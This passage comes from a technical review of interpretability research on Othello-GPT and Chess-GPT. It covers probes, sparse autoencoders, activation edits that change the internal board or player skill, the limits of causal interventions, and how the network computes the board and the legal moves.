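The linear black-and-white probe does worse than a record of placements, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. Garg also tested this by giving a linear probe both the placement record and the activations. Adding the activations did not improve on the record's accuracy with black-and-white labels, but raised it by 18 percentage points with mine/yours labels.

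The nonlinear probe's share of 0.45 understates the original finding. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues did, and reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with their 98.3%. Their figure gives a share of about 0.91 under the same formula, although the two teams tested on different sets of positions. However, the floor could also be higher, because a predictor that approximated flips with rough rules would beat 80%, leaving less of the probe's accuracy to attribute to the network. Such rules would have to be nearly perfect to account for the linear mine/yours result.

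### Pieces and player skill in Chess-GPT

These results all concern random games. Chess-GPT gave Karvonen a way to test whether a network trained on human play also develops a board that a linear probe can read. A chess square has 13 possible contents: it can be empty, or it can hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The probe therefore has 13 rows of weights instead of three:

P(i, ℓ) = softmax(A(ℓ) · W(i, ℓ)),

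where A(ℓ) is the list of 512 activations after layer ℓ, and W(i, ℓ) is a 512 × 13 table of weights for square i at that layer.

Following the mine/yours finding, Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes don't have to compute an exclusive-or. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others, none of which the network had seen in training.

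| Best accuracy (%) | Content of squares | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16-layer Chess-GPT | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8-layer Chess-GPT | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0 | 70.2 |

For the larger network, this is again about one misread square on every four boards. The untrained networks' 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because at least half of the squares on a chessboard are always empty and many pieces spend much of the game where they started. An untrained network is also an easy baseline to beat. A predictor that only recorded the last piece to arrive on each square would probably do well, although it would often miss which square the piece had left. A baseline like Garg's would show how much of the 99.6% depends on working out which squares pieces have left.

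The 99.6% accuracy in reading the board on human games shows that networks can learn a clear representation of the board without huge sets of random games, which the results from the championship Othello-GPT had put in doubt.

The board read from the activations was most accurate after layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and after about layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. The larger network spread the computation over about twice as many layers, and its board was slightly more accurate. Karvonen had expected it to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

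Unlike moves in random games, moves in human games also depend on the players' skill, so a network that can estimate skill should predict them better. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's Elo rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so even a crude estimate could not be far off.

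Karvonen therefore switched to the easier, more clear-cut question of whether a player was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, about 21 percentage points more often than on an untrained version of the same network. This is good evidence that training made skill easier to read from the activations, but it does not show whether the probe relies on the quality of the moves or, for example, on a style of opening that strong players favour.

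Probes read player skill most accurately at the last layer, and the board at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill separately while it computes the board and possible moves, and that the estimate influences the choice of move near the end of the network. Skill probes also became more accurate with depth in untrained networks, which is unexplained and makes layers harder to compare.

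### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only what its labels describe, as the black-and-white episode illustrates. A sparse autoencoder avoids this restriction at first, because it learns from activations alone. It is a small network that approximates each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is zero or positive, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises large values of f, so most of them are zero for any input. Researchers hope each direction, or feature, will then stand for something recognisable.

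Board games provide a list of the features that a good autoencoder should find, which nobody has for ordinary language models. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders each for chess and Othello on activations from the sixth layer. They then compared the features with facts such as "there is a knight on f3". The list contains 768 such facts for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello.

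They used two measures based on the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Coverage is the average F1 score of the single best feature for each fact. Board reconstruction lets several features contribute to each fact. The team first found features that were right at least 95% of the time when they signalled a given fact in 1,000 games, then used these features together to rebuild the boards in another 1,000 games.

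| Score from 0 to 1 | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders, trained without labels, recovered most of the board from trained networks and almost none of it from untrained ones. This makes it less likely that probes impose the board on the activations. The features tended to describe pieces relative to the player to move, such as "my king is pinned". The team used only positions with White to play to keep the comparison simple.

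Coverage was much lower than reconstruction, so the dictionary doesn't have one entry per piece and square. For example, a feature might respond only when a knight is on f3 and a pawn is on e4. It would reliably indicate the knight when active, but would miss positions with a knight on f3 and no pawn on e4. Many other features reflected surface properties of the text, such as the most recent token. Some responded to larger patterns, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

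The result depends considerably on the method and the measure. Cao and colleagues cite another 2024 attempt, by Robert Huben and colleagues, in which autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Scoring also still depends on labels, because an autoencoder gets credit only for features that match facts on the researchers' list. A network that describes the board in an unfamiliar but effective way would therefore score poorly.

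Cao and colleagues used autoencoders in 2026 to look for signs of rule-breaking instead of pieces. Linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations could classify moves in the transcript as legal or illegal, and illegal moves by the kind of rule they broke. The team also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by comparing how far the activations shift from one move to the next before and after a suspect move. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one in about 68% of random pairs, where chance is 50%. Measuring the shifts in the features of one type of autoencoder raised this to about 75%. This method detects illegal moves far less reliably than linear probes read the board.

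### Comparing seven networks with each other

Yuan and Søgaard compared pairs of networks trained on the same Othello games, using methods developed to match words across languages. They avoided probes, objecting that a probe can exploit accidental correlations and that 64 separate classifiers reveal little about how a network arranges the board as a whole.

The method fits a linear map W that brings WF₁ as close as possible to F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are the final-layer activations of two networks. The supervised version trains on pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version, which has no pairs, trains a classifier to distinguish mapped activations from those of the target network, while adjusting W to make the two harder to tell apart. Further rounds of matching then refine the map. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped and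 target activations, which is 100% when they point in the same direction.

Across seven pairs of networks, the scores ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the networks learn similar features of the board. They also say that networks can reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", their term for identifying the right positions on a board without any training that links moves to a board.

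The similarity scores don't support that second claim, because they compare one move-trained network with another without using the board state. Two networks could be similar because both track the discs, or because both have learned how many moves have passed or which moves tend to follow each other. A comparison with untrained networks, or with networks trained on scrambled games, would help distinguish these explanations.

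In a comparison of networks trained on only 20,000 games, the highest similarity was 97.2%, between BART and Mistral on synthetic games. Yet these networks still made many mistakes about the position, and their top predictions were illegal 31.7% and 34.4% of the time, respectively. The same pair scored only 79.1% in the supervised version, although information about which activations belong together should make matching easier. Both results are reasons for caution in treating the scores as a measure of shared knowledge.

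Yuan and Søgaard tested each model design both trained from scratch and pretrained on ordinary language. The pretraining data may have included descriptions of Othello or boards laid out as text, so a pretrained model's success would be poor evidence that a board can emerge from moves alone. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest fixed, which would preserve most of what a pretrained version had learned from language.

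This does not explain the similarity scores, because all of them come from the versions without language training. Pretraining also did not generally help with the game. When trained on all the championship games, the pretrained GPT-2 made illegal predictions 13.6% of the time, against 5.6% for the version trained from scratch. Mistral was an exception, with 3.3% against 4.2%. The study is useful evidence that many designs can learn to predict legal moves without language training, but it provides little evidence that they represent the board internally.

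Yuan and Søgaard also looked at which squares have similar vectors inside a network. In the examples they show, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was its neighbour on the board. Earlier, Li and colleagues had plotted the weights of their probes and found that the points for the 64 squares formed a distorted grid. These patterns suggest that the networks learn some geometry, but correlations between moves could produce part of them, because neighbouring squares tend to become playable at similar times.

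### What a probe cannot show

Probes can read a property from a network's activations even if that property has no effect on what the network does. For example, probes read almost three-quarters of the squares correctly from the untrained Othello-GPT, yet 93% of its predictions are illegal. Training could likewise leave accurate information about the board in activations that later layers do not use. Nanda and colleagues, citing Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, note that probes establish correlation, not causation. They and Karvonen therefore changed activations along the directions their probes had found.

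Probes also leave open whether the network represents the board in the same terms as the probe. A linear probe shows only that a description is easy to extract. This limit applies even to "mine" and "yours", the labels that turned a failed linear probe into a nearly perfect one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. One could equally call this a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance, which is the quantity that Newton's law uses.

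Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that even the mine/yours board has more than one good description. An ordinary linear probe treats it as 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. Nothing in that description connects "mine on C4" with "mine on C5" or "yours on C4". Their structured probe instead learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each content, which all combinations share. It converts the activations into a matrix B and computes the score

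s(square, content) = rᵀBf.

This probe also classified about 99% of squares correctly, using 56,582 parameters compared with the linear probe's 98,304. The vectors for the three possible contents of a square needed only two dimensions, one separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating "mine" from "yours". Another version, which built each square from a row and a column, worked about as well.

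Lee and colleagues also recovered the ordinary linear probes almost exactly from the structured one. They suggest that the separate directions may be projections of a richer structure in which the network combines squares with their contents. Both kinds of probe read nearly the whole board, so comparing their accuracy doesn't establish which description is right.

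## Changing the internal board

Researchers test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that a probe decodes from its activations. They keep the input moves the same and edit the activations while the network runs, until the probe decodes a different board. If the network uses the decoded board, its predicted moves should become legal for the edited board, even if they are illegal in the actual game.

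In this example, the game opened with C5, so White is to play. The left board shows the true position. On the right board, an edit has changed D5 from black to white.

```
      true          edited
     3 4 5 6       3 4 5 6
C    . . B .       . . B .
D    . B B .       . B W .
E    . W B .       . W B .
F    . . . .       . . . .
```

White's legal moves are C4, C6 and E6 on the true board, and B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5 on the edited one. A successful edit therefore has to remove C6 from the network's predictions and add B5, D3 and F5. An edit that just damaged the network might well remove a legal move, but it would be unlikely to add the right new ones.

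### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind, using their nonlinear probes. To train a probe, researchers adjust its weights to fit the activations. For an edit, the team kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x instead:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the edited board and α sets the step size. L measures how far the probe's output is from B′. For a single square, L is −log of the probability the probe assigns to the new content. If the probe assigns "D5 is white" a probability of 1%, L is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1. The derivative shows how a small change in each of the 512 activations would affect L, so each step moves the activations in the direction that lowers L fastest. After enough steps, the probe classifies D5 as white.

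Li and colleagues edited the network's activations only at the last position in the sequence, from which the network predicts the next move. A single edit did not last, because attention in the later layers still copies information from earlier positions, which the edit has not touched. In one example, the probe decoded the new colour of a disc on C4 right after an edit at the fifth layer, but the old colour again one layer later. They therefore edited the output of a chosen layer, then the output of each later layer in turn as it ran. After some of these edits, the later layers stopped restoring the old colour.

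Editing worked best when it started at the fourth layer and covered the last five of the eight. Starting earlier disturbs layers where the internal board is not yet reliable, while starting later leaves too few layers to compute the legal moves from the new board.

The team tested the method on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For each edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves. They then counted the illegal moves among them (false positives) and the legal moves missing from them (false negatives). In the example above, N is 5. If the network's top five were B5, C4, D3, E6 and C6, the error score would be 2, because C6 is illegal and F5 is missing.

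| Average errors per board | Without an edit | With an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both lists contain N moves, so every false positive comes with a false negative, and a board with any error has at least two errors. Since the average was 0.12, the network's predictions were entirely correct on at least 94% of the reachable boards.

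Unreachable boards are the harder test because no training game can lead to them. The edited board in the example is unreachable because Black always has four discs and White one after the first move. An edit that produces a reachable board might push the network towards the activations and predictions of a familiar game. No game provides such predictions for an unreachable board, so the network has to derive them from the squares. However, legality depends on single lines of discs, and an unreachable board can consist entirely of ordinary lines, which makes the test less extreme.

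### Editing with a single vector

Once Nanda and colleagues had found that linear probes can read the board as "mine", "yours" and "empty", they could replace the gradient steps with one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp_d

The vector p_d is the probe's direction for the desired content of a square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Adding the "mine" direction for a square flips an opponent's disc there, and adding the "empty" direction erases a disc. On 1,000 test cases, flipping left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing left 0.02, compared with 2.73. The gradient method averaged 0.12 errors for flipping and 0.11 for erasing.

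The simpler method, vector addition, also provides better evidence. Gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers differently for each position, in whatever way produces the desired probe output. Vector addition uses the same direction in every game, so its success suggests that this direction encodes the content of the square.

Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers still use what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, or that the network repairs itself after a disturbance, as larger language models sometimes do. Li and colleagues give a related explanation in their 2025 paper on the definition of world models. Later layers receive the vectors at all positions in the sequence, but the edits change only the last one. Repeating the edit at several layers compensates for the information coming from the unedited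 positions, so a method that edited every position might need only one layer. Chawla and colleagues added vectors at every layer in their 2026 study of Othello variants, but warn that this may "over-intervene".

### Where in the network and the game edits work

Editing a single layer is less powerful but can show where the network uses the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and made such edits. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the network on the game with B played. At one layer, they replaced the activations with ones that the probe decodes as the board after A. They produced these activations by training an approximate inverse of the probe, which converts a board into activations. If the network uses the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should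 resemble those it gives when A has been played.

Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two of the eight layers, although the probe reads 99.5% of squares correctly there, so the board is still present in layers that no longer use it. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there to choose moves, and that late in the game it may rely on surface statistics instead.

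They also found that a single-layer transformer does not use the board that a linear probe can partly read from it. The network made legal predictions about 95% of the time, but edits along the probe's directions did not make its predictions follow the new board. This is less surprising given that the network's only layer is also its last, so after the edit only the final matrix that converts activations into scores remains. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much like the eight-layer one.

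In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin replaced the whole board. Baldwin trained an eight-layer network on 5 million random games, then used an approximate inverse of its linear probe to convert the board from a different game into 512 activations. These replaced all the activations at the last position after one layer. The method destroys anything in the residual stream that the board probe does not capture, but the network could still largely separate legal from illegal moves on the new board.

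Across about 28,000 such replacements, those made after the fourth and fifth layers worked best, although the probe was most accurate at the sixth. When Baldwin replaced the board earlier, the later layers mostly restored the original one. When the replacement came too late, the activations lacked information the network needs to choose legal moves.

Baldwin also added a "black to play" vector after the first layer when White was due to move. The later layers then computed a board that largely fitted Black's turn. In one example, the network gave high probability to nearly all the right moves but also to two wrong ones, because it had rebuilt the board imperfectly. The network therefore seems to use the turn to compute the board.

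### Latent saliency maps

Edits can also reveal which squares matter for a particular prediction. Li and colleagues changed the squares of a board one at a time and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move fell:

saliency of square s = p(move, no edit) − p(move, s edited)

They coloured each square by this value and called the result a latent saliency map. The map is "latent" because it describes the board inside the network, whereas an ordinary saliency map would describe the input, which here is the list of moves.

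In the position after C5, White can play C6 because it traps the black disc on D5 against the white disc on E4. Changing either disc makes C6 illegal, so both squares should have high saliency. Changing D4 leaves the move legal, so D4 should have almost none.

The synthetic version of Othello-GPT produced maps like this, with almost no squares standing out except those that made the move legal. In the championship version, those squares usually stood out too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute the extra squares to the training games, in which strong players chose between legal moves by looking at the whole board. Some of the difference could also come from the edits, which were probably less precise in the championship version because its probes were less accurate.

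The maps show the effect of changing one square at a time, so they also miss some squares that help make a move legal. If a move traps discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves it legal, and neither line stands out. If a move traps two discs in a row, only the one next to the new disc stands out, because the move stays legal when the other changes colour. The maps by Hazineh and colleagues also include illegal moves and show which flips would raise those moves' scores.

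### Deleting chess pieces

Karvonen applied the vector method to Chess-GPT. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal board by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece on that square. Karvonen left the text of the game unchanged, then drew five moves from the network's predictions and checked whether they were legal, both on the real board and on the board without the piece.

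| Legal moves (%) | Real board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The rise from about 41% to between 90% and 92% is less impressive than the Othello result. Karvonen deliberately removed the piece the network was going to move, and the unedited network scored so low mostly because it still moved that piece. An edit that only discouraged this one move would also raise the score, since most other moves stay legal when a piece disappears.

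On the real board, about 15% of the larger network's moves after the edit were illegal, typically because it moved another piece onto the square that the deleted piece still occupied. This suggests that the edit made the square count as empty for the other pieces too, since discouraging one move would not explain these errors.

Editing a single layer of the smaller network again worked best in the middle layers. The success rate was 85.5% at the fifth layer and 42.5% at the last, barely above the rate without any edit. At the first layer it was 7.7%, well below the unedited rate. Karvonen also tried many edit strengths for each position and found one that produced legal moves in about 98% of cases. This figure is an upper limit, because choosing the strength this way requires checking the moves first.

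### A vector for playing skill

The same method works for player skill, which is not part of the board state. Karvonen averaged Chess-GPT's activations between turns 25 and 35, separately for 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average to get a skill vector. Adding this vector at every character of the game should make the network predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should make the network predict the moves of weaker ones. Karvonen tested this in 5,000 games per setting against the weakest level of Stockfish.

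| Win rate (%) | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Lower win rates are weak evidence because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98% of its moves stayed legal. Adding the vector gave stronger evidence. It raised the larger network's win rate after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the network must have been capable of better moves than it was predicting.

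This supports Karvonen's explanation that the network imitates weak players after random openings. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. There was less to gain in games from the normal starting position, perhaps because the average player in the training games was already stronger than the network.

The vector may represent more than skill. Strong and weak players also tend to choose different openings and reach different positions by turn 25, and the difference between the averages reflects those openings and positions as well. A vector derived from the skill probe worked almost as well in the larger network, with a win rate of 42.2%, but the probe could have learned from the same differences.

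### Side effects

A good edit should change its target and leave unrelated information alone. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) takes this requirement from earlier work on causal edits. Edits to the game networks only partly meet it. When Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2, the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct.

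Baldwin traced one such error in Othello. Flipping A1 should not have affected the legal moves, but the network wrongly gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped B2. The directions for the two squares are not perpendicular, so moving the activations along one also moves them along the other. The network's mistake was consistent with its altered board, so it is still evidence that the network uses that board. It remains unclear whether the network itself mixes the two squares or the probe learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

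Li and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by adding a penalty for altering other squares, but it did not clearly help. The average error in this test was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 across the penalty strengths they tried.

A property can also be easy to detect with probes but hard to edit. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. Probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy, but similar probes reached 93% on a network trained without such games, presumably because the preference can be inferred from the positions of the discs. Edits sometimes changed the move the network ranked highest but never fully reversed its bias towards the favoured corner. They also disrupted the internal board, which later layers gradually restored.

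### Does the network normally use what the edit changes?

A successful edit shows that the network can be made to change its predictions. The network may not make its ordinary predictions in the same way, and several papers since 2023 give reasons to doubt that it does.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an edit can succeed through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose that two inputs differ by 2 units along a direction u, which has no effect on the output. They do not differ along a perpendicular direction w, which would affect the output if anything ever changed it. A researcher now copies the activation from one input to the other along the diagonal direction

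v = (u + w)/√2.

The copy moves the activation by 1 unit along u and 1 unit along w. The change along w alters the output, although neither input would have produced that change. The correlation with the property comes from u and the effect on the output comes from w, so the direction v only seems to carry the property.

Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in language models, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by rewarding edits that produce the desired output. They argue that edits to the residual stream, like those in the game networks, are less prone to the problem. Another advantage of the board edits is that their directions come from probes trained only to read the board, not to change predictions. Researchers did choose the layers and edit strengths that worked best, but this gave them far less freedom than searching over all directions.

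Edits without any search can also go wrong. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common intervention methods produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate hidden pathways. In a small worked example, two internal units respond to inputs of class A, and a third stays inactive for all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input of class B makes the network classify it as A, but only because the third unit switches on. Karvonen's skill vector is also a difference between averages, so this objection applies to it.

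Grant and colleagues also warn that an edit can look harmless in the tested situations but change behaviour in others. They recommend measuring how unnatural the edited activations are and testing each edit in many contexts. The Othello edits do well on the second recommendation, since they were tested on thousands of positions.

The first recommendation may be less useful than it appears. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so they knew which edits succeeded for the wrong reason. In a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", these edits tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, by two common measures of distance. When the planted pathways were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended on them.

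In unmodified models, however, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is moderately reassuring for the game networks, where nobody planted a mechanism. But the check caught under 3% of the wrong-mechanism successes when only the combination of neurons was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% when single neurons left their normal range.

A strong effect does not settle the matter either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared edits along a learned direction with edits that copy the whole activation from another input. In one example, editing a single learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the remaining directions must have cancelled two thirds of the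 learned direction's effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead of to maximise its own effect.

The Othello error score is a stricter test than checking for a large change in one answer, because it requires the right set of moves. But it depends only on how the network ranks moves, so an edit much stronger than any natural difference between boards could still get a perfect score. Hazineh and colleagues' check is better in this respect because they compared the edited network's scores with those the unedited network gives when the target board actually occurs.

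This kind of check is impossible for unreachable boards, because no natural activations correspond to them. These boards provide the best evidence against recall of familiar games, but they are also the most open to objections about unnatural activations. The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues favours testing a causal world model beyond the activations that real inputs produce, whereas Grant and colleagues would ask whether the network still works in its usual way with such activations.

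Hidden pathways could explain an occasional success, but they are unlikely to explain the Othello results as a whole. A pathway that training never used would have to produce the correct legal moves for thousands of boards, including moves that the actual game rules out. An edit also leaves the list of moves unchanged, so any route from that list to the predictions that bypasses the board should still favour the moves that were legal before the edit. The low error rates mean that such routes are too weak to override an edit of the strength used, though they could still contribute when the board is not edited. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence for a learned board representation with a demonstrated role in prediction. This meets the weaker condition for a causal world model in the 2025 definition. Meeting the stronger condition, that the board alone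 determines the predictions, would require ruling out the other routes.

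## How the network computes the board

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but not how it computes that board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. Researchers have partly worked out both steps by examining the network's attention heads and neurons. Each of the eight layers has eight heads, which copy information between positions in the move list, and 2,048 neurons in its feed-forward part. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one position. If the sum is high enough, the neuron fires and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Researchers number the layers from 0 to 7, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in the second layer.

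### Which squares are occupied

Since discs never leave the board, the network only has to check whether a square's token appears in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this. A head reads from a token's vector through one table of weights, V, and writes to other positions through another, O. What head h writes about move m is therefore

played(h, m) = E(m) · V(h) · O(h),

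where E(m) is the token's vector.

If this vector marks the square as played, it should point away from the probe's direction for "empty". The cosine similarity between the two, which is −1 for opposite vectors, averaged −0.862 across the 60 playable squares. A probe's accuracy at distinguishing empty from occupied squares also rose from 76.8% just before the first attention step to 98.9% just after it.

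As a second check, Nanda and colleagues took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and replaced that move with another legal one. They measured how this changed each first-layer head's contribution to the probe's "empty" reading for A4. Different heads responded depending on which player had played A4.

In 2024, researchers reverse-engineered parts of Othello-GPT and described how it tracks recent moves. The network doesn't need attention to read the newest move, because that move's token is already at the current position. A "move detector" neuron there also helps mark the square as occupied. One attention head brings in the square played one move earlier, and another brings in the square played two moves earlier. The researchers found the network using this mechanism in all 50 games they examined, but they did not check whether it has other mechanisms.

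### Who placed a disc, and which discs turned over

In the first layer, two heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and three attend only to the opponent's moves. Since the players alternate, each of these heads attends to every other move. This gives the network the original owner of each disc, expressed as "mine" or "yours".

The method should fail after a player misses a turn, because the input doesn't mark missed turns. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in 98.67% of those after a missed turn. Illegal predictions were about 20 times as common after a missed turn but still rare, which suggests that the network can partly compensate.

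A record of who placed each disc matches the board on only about 80% of squares, because it ignores flips. Nanda and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. The probes' F1 score rose from 0.75 at the earliest layer tested to 0.97 in the later layers, so the network represents flips as well as the resulting board.

They also edited this information. In each test, they subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for a disc that had just turned over, so that the network should predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The flip information therefore affects the predictions, but less completely than the information about who owns each disc, since editing ownership directly left only 0.10 errors in a similar test.

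### Why the network cannot update one board move by move

A recurrent network passes a running state from each input to the next, so it can update one board after every move. Othello-GPT has too few layers to make these updates one by one for a whole game, and it cannot reuse the boards it finished computing at earlier positions.

Suppose the network finishes computing the board in layer 5 at every position in the list. Attention in any layer can use only what earlier layers produced, so position 20 can't receive the finished board from position 19 until layer 6. By then, position 20 has already finished its own board.

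The network can therefore only take unfinished results from earlier positions. For the same reason, no single component can work out the flips for every move from a correct board. The discs a move flips depend on the current colours, which depend on earlier flips, so the component would need its own earlier results as input.

### A rule for one column

The network can still use rough rules that don't depend on a fully computed board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of these rules in detail. It involves A4, on the top edge of the board, and the three squares directly below it, B4, C4 and D4. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron L1N421 fires and pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

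The diagram shows this column before and after Black plays A4 in two different games.

```
        rule is right        rule misfires
       before   after       before   after
A4       .        B           .        B
B4       W        B           W        W
C4       W        B           W        W
D4       B        B           W        W
E4       W        W           W        W
F4       .        .           .        .
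```

On the left, Black traps B4 and C4 against D4. White moves next, and all three discs now belong to White's opponent, so "theirs" is correct. On the right, the column has no black disc to trap the white ones against, and Black's move is legal only because it traps discs along another line. The three discs are still White's, but the neuron fires anyway because B4 and C4 are occupied. The 2024 team found that when the rule misfires, the network takes longer to settle these squares, and that later layers correct the errors.

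The rule is probably weak because of where it sits in the network. Occupancy is available right after the first attention step, but accurate colours take several more layers. A neuron in layer 1 can therefore reliably test whether B4 is occupied, but not which player's piece is on it.

The check on B4 depends on neuron L0N377, one layer earlier, which blocks L1N421. If B4 comes before A4 in the move list, three attention heads switch L0N377 off, so L1N421 can fire. L1N421 does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board, so the network would need other neurons for the column below A5.

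The team suspected that Othello-GPT computes the whole board this way, using a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that are each usually right and whose combined outputs determine the state of each square. They also cited as evidence that the probe's readings often rise and fall between layers 0 and 4 before settling around layer 5, as one would expect if unreliable rules kept correcting each other. However, the team had fully traced only one rule and could not exclude that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

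### Copying colours from earlier positions

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) gives attention a larger role. Maar found that most heads throughout the network attend mainly to one player's moves, and usually more to recent moves than to distant ones. The attention weights vary little from game to game. Across 200 games, their average variance was 0.0007, or a typical deviation of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

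Maar hypothesises that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions. Two moves earlier, the same player was about to move, so "mine" and "yours" meant what they mean now and a head can copy them unchanged. One move earlier, they meant the opposite, so a head has to swap them, which it can do by reversing the sign along one direction. Most discs keep their colour on any given move, so even a partly computed earlier board is a good first estimate of the current one.

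Maar also plotted board accuracy by layer and by position in the game. In each layer, the board was very accurate up to some move and less accurate after it. This fits each layer extending the correct boards further into the game by copying from positions that are already right. It would also fit a bag of heuristics, because later boards depend on more flips and may need more rounds of correction.

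Attention heads cannot compute Othello's disc flips by copying alone. With fixed attention weights, a head can only take weighted sums of what earlier positions contain, but whether a disc flips depends on a combination of several squares. Neurons must therefore do part of the computation. Researchers have studied this less in chess, but Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how a transformer trained on PGN records computes the board.

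### From the board to legal moves

The 2024 team defined a "pattern" as a line that makes a move legal, running from the empty square through the trapped discs to the disc at the far end. They counted 1,036 patterns on the board.

The team then looked for neurons that fire when the board contains any of a small group of patterns that each make the same move legal. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons did this with an F1 score above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the team lowered the threshold to 0.9 and no longer required each neuron to correspond to a single move.

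These percentages are probably too low. A direct count of the lines gives 1,036 only if it includes 76 that start from the four centre squares, which are never empty. Without them, 960 remain, and coverage rises to about 81% at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one.

The team switched off the neurons to test whether they affect the network's predictions. Doing this in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move in question by an average of 1.5%, while the probabilities for other squares changed by 0.03%. Doing it in layer 7 raised the move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there normally lower it. The team suggests that these neurons even out the predictions, because training on random games rewards the network for giving every legal move the same probability.

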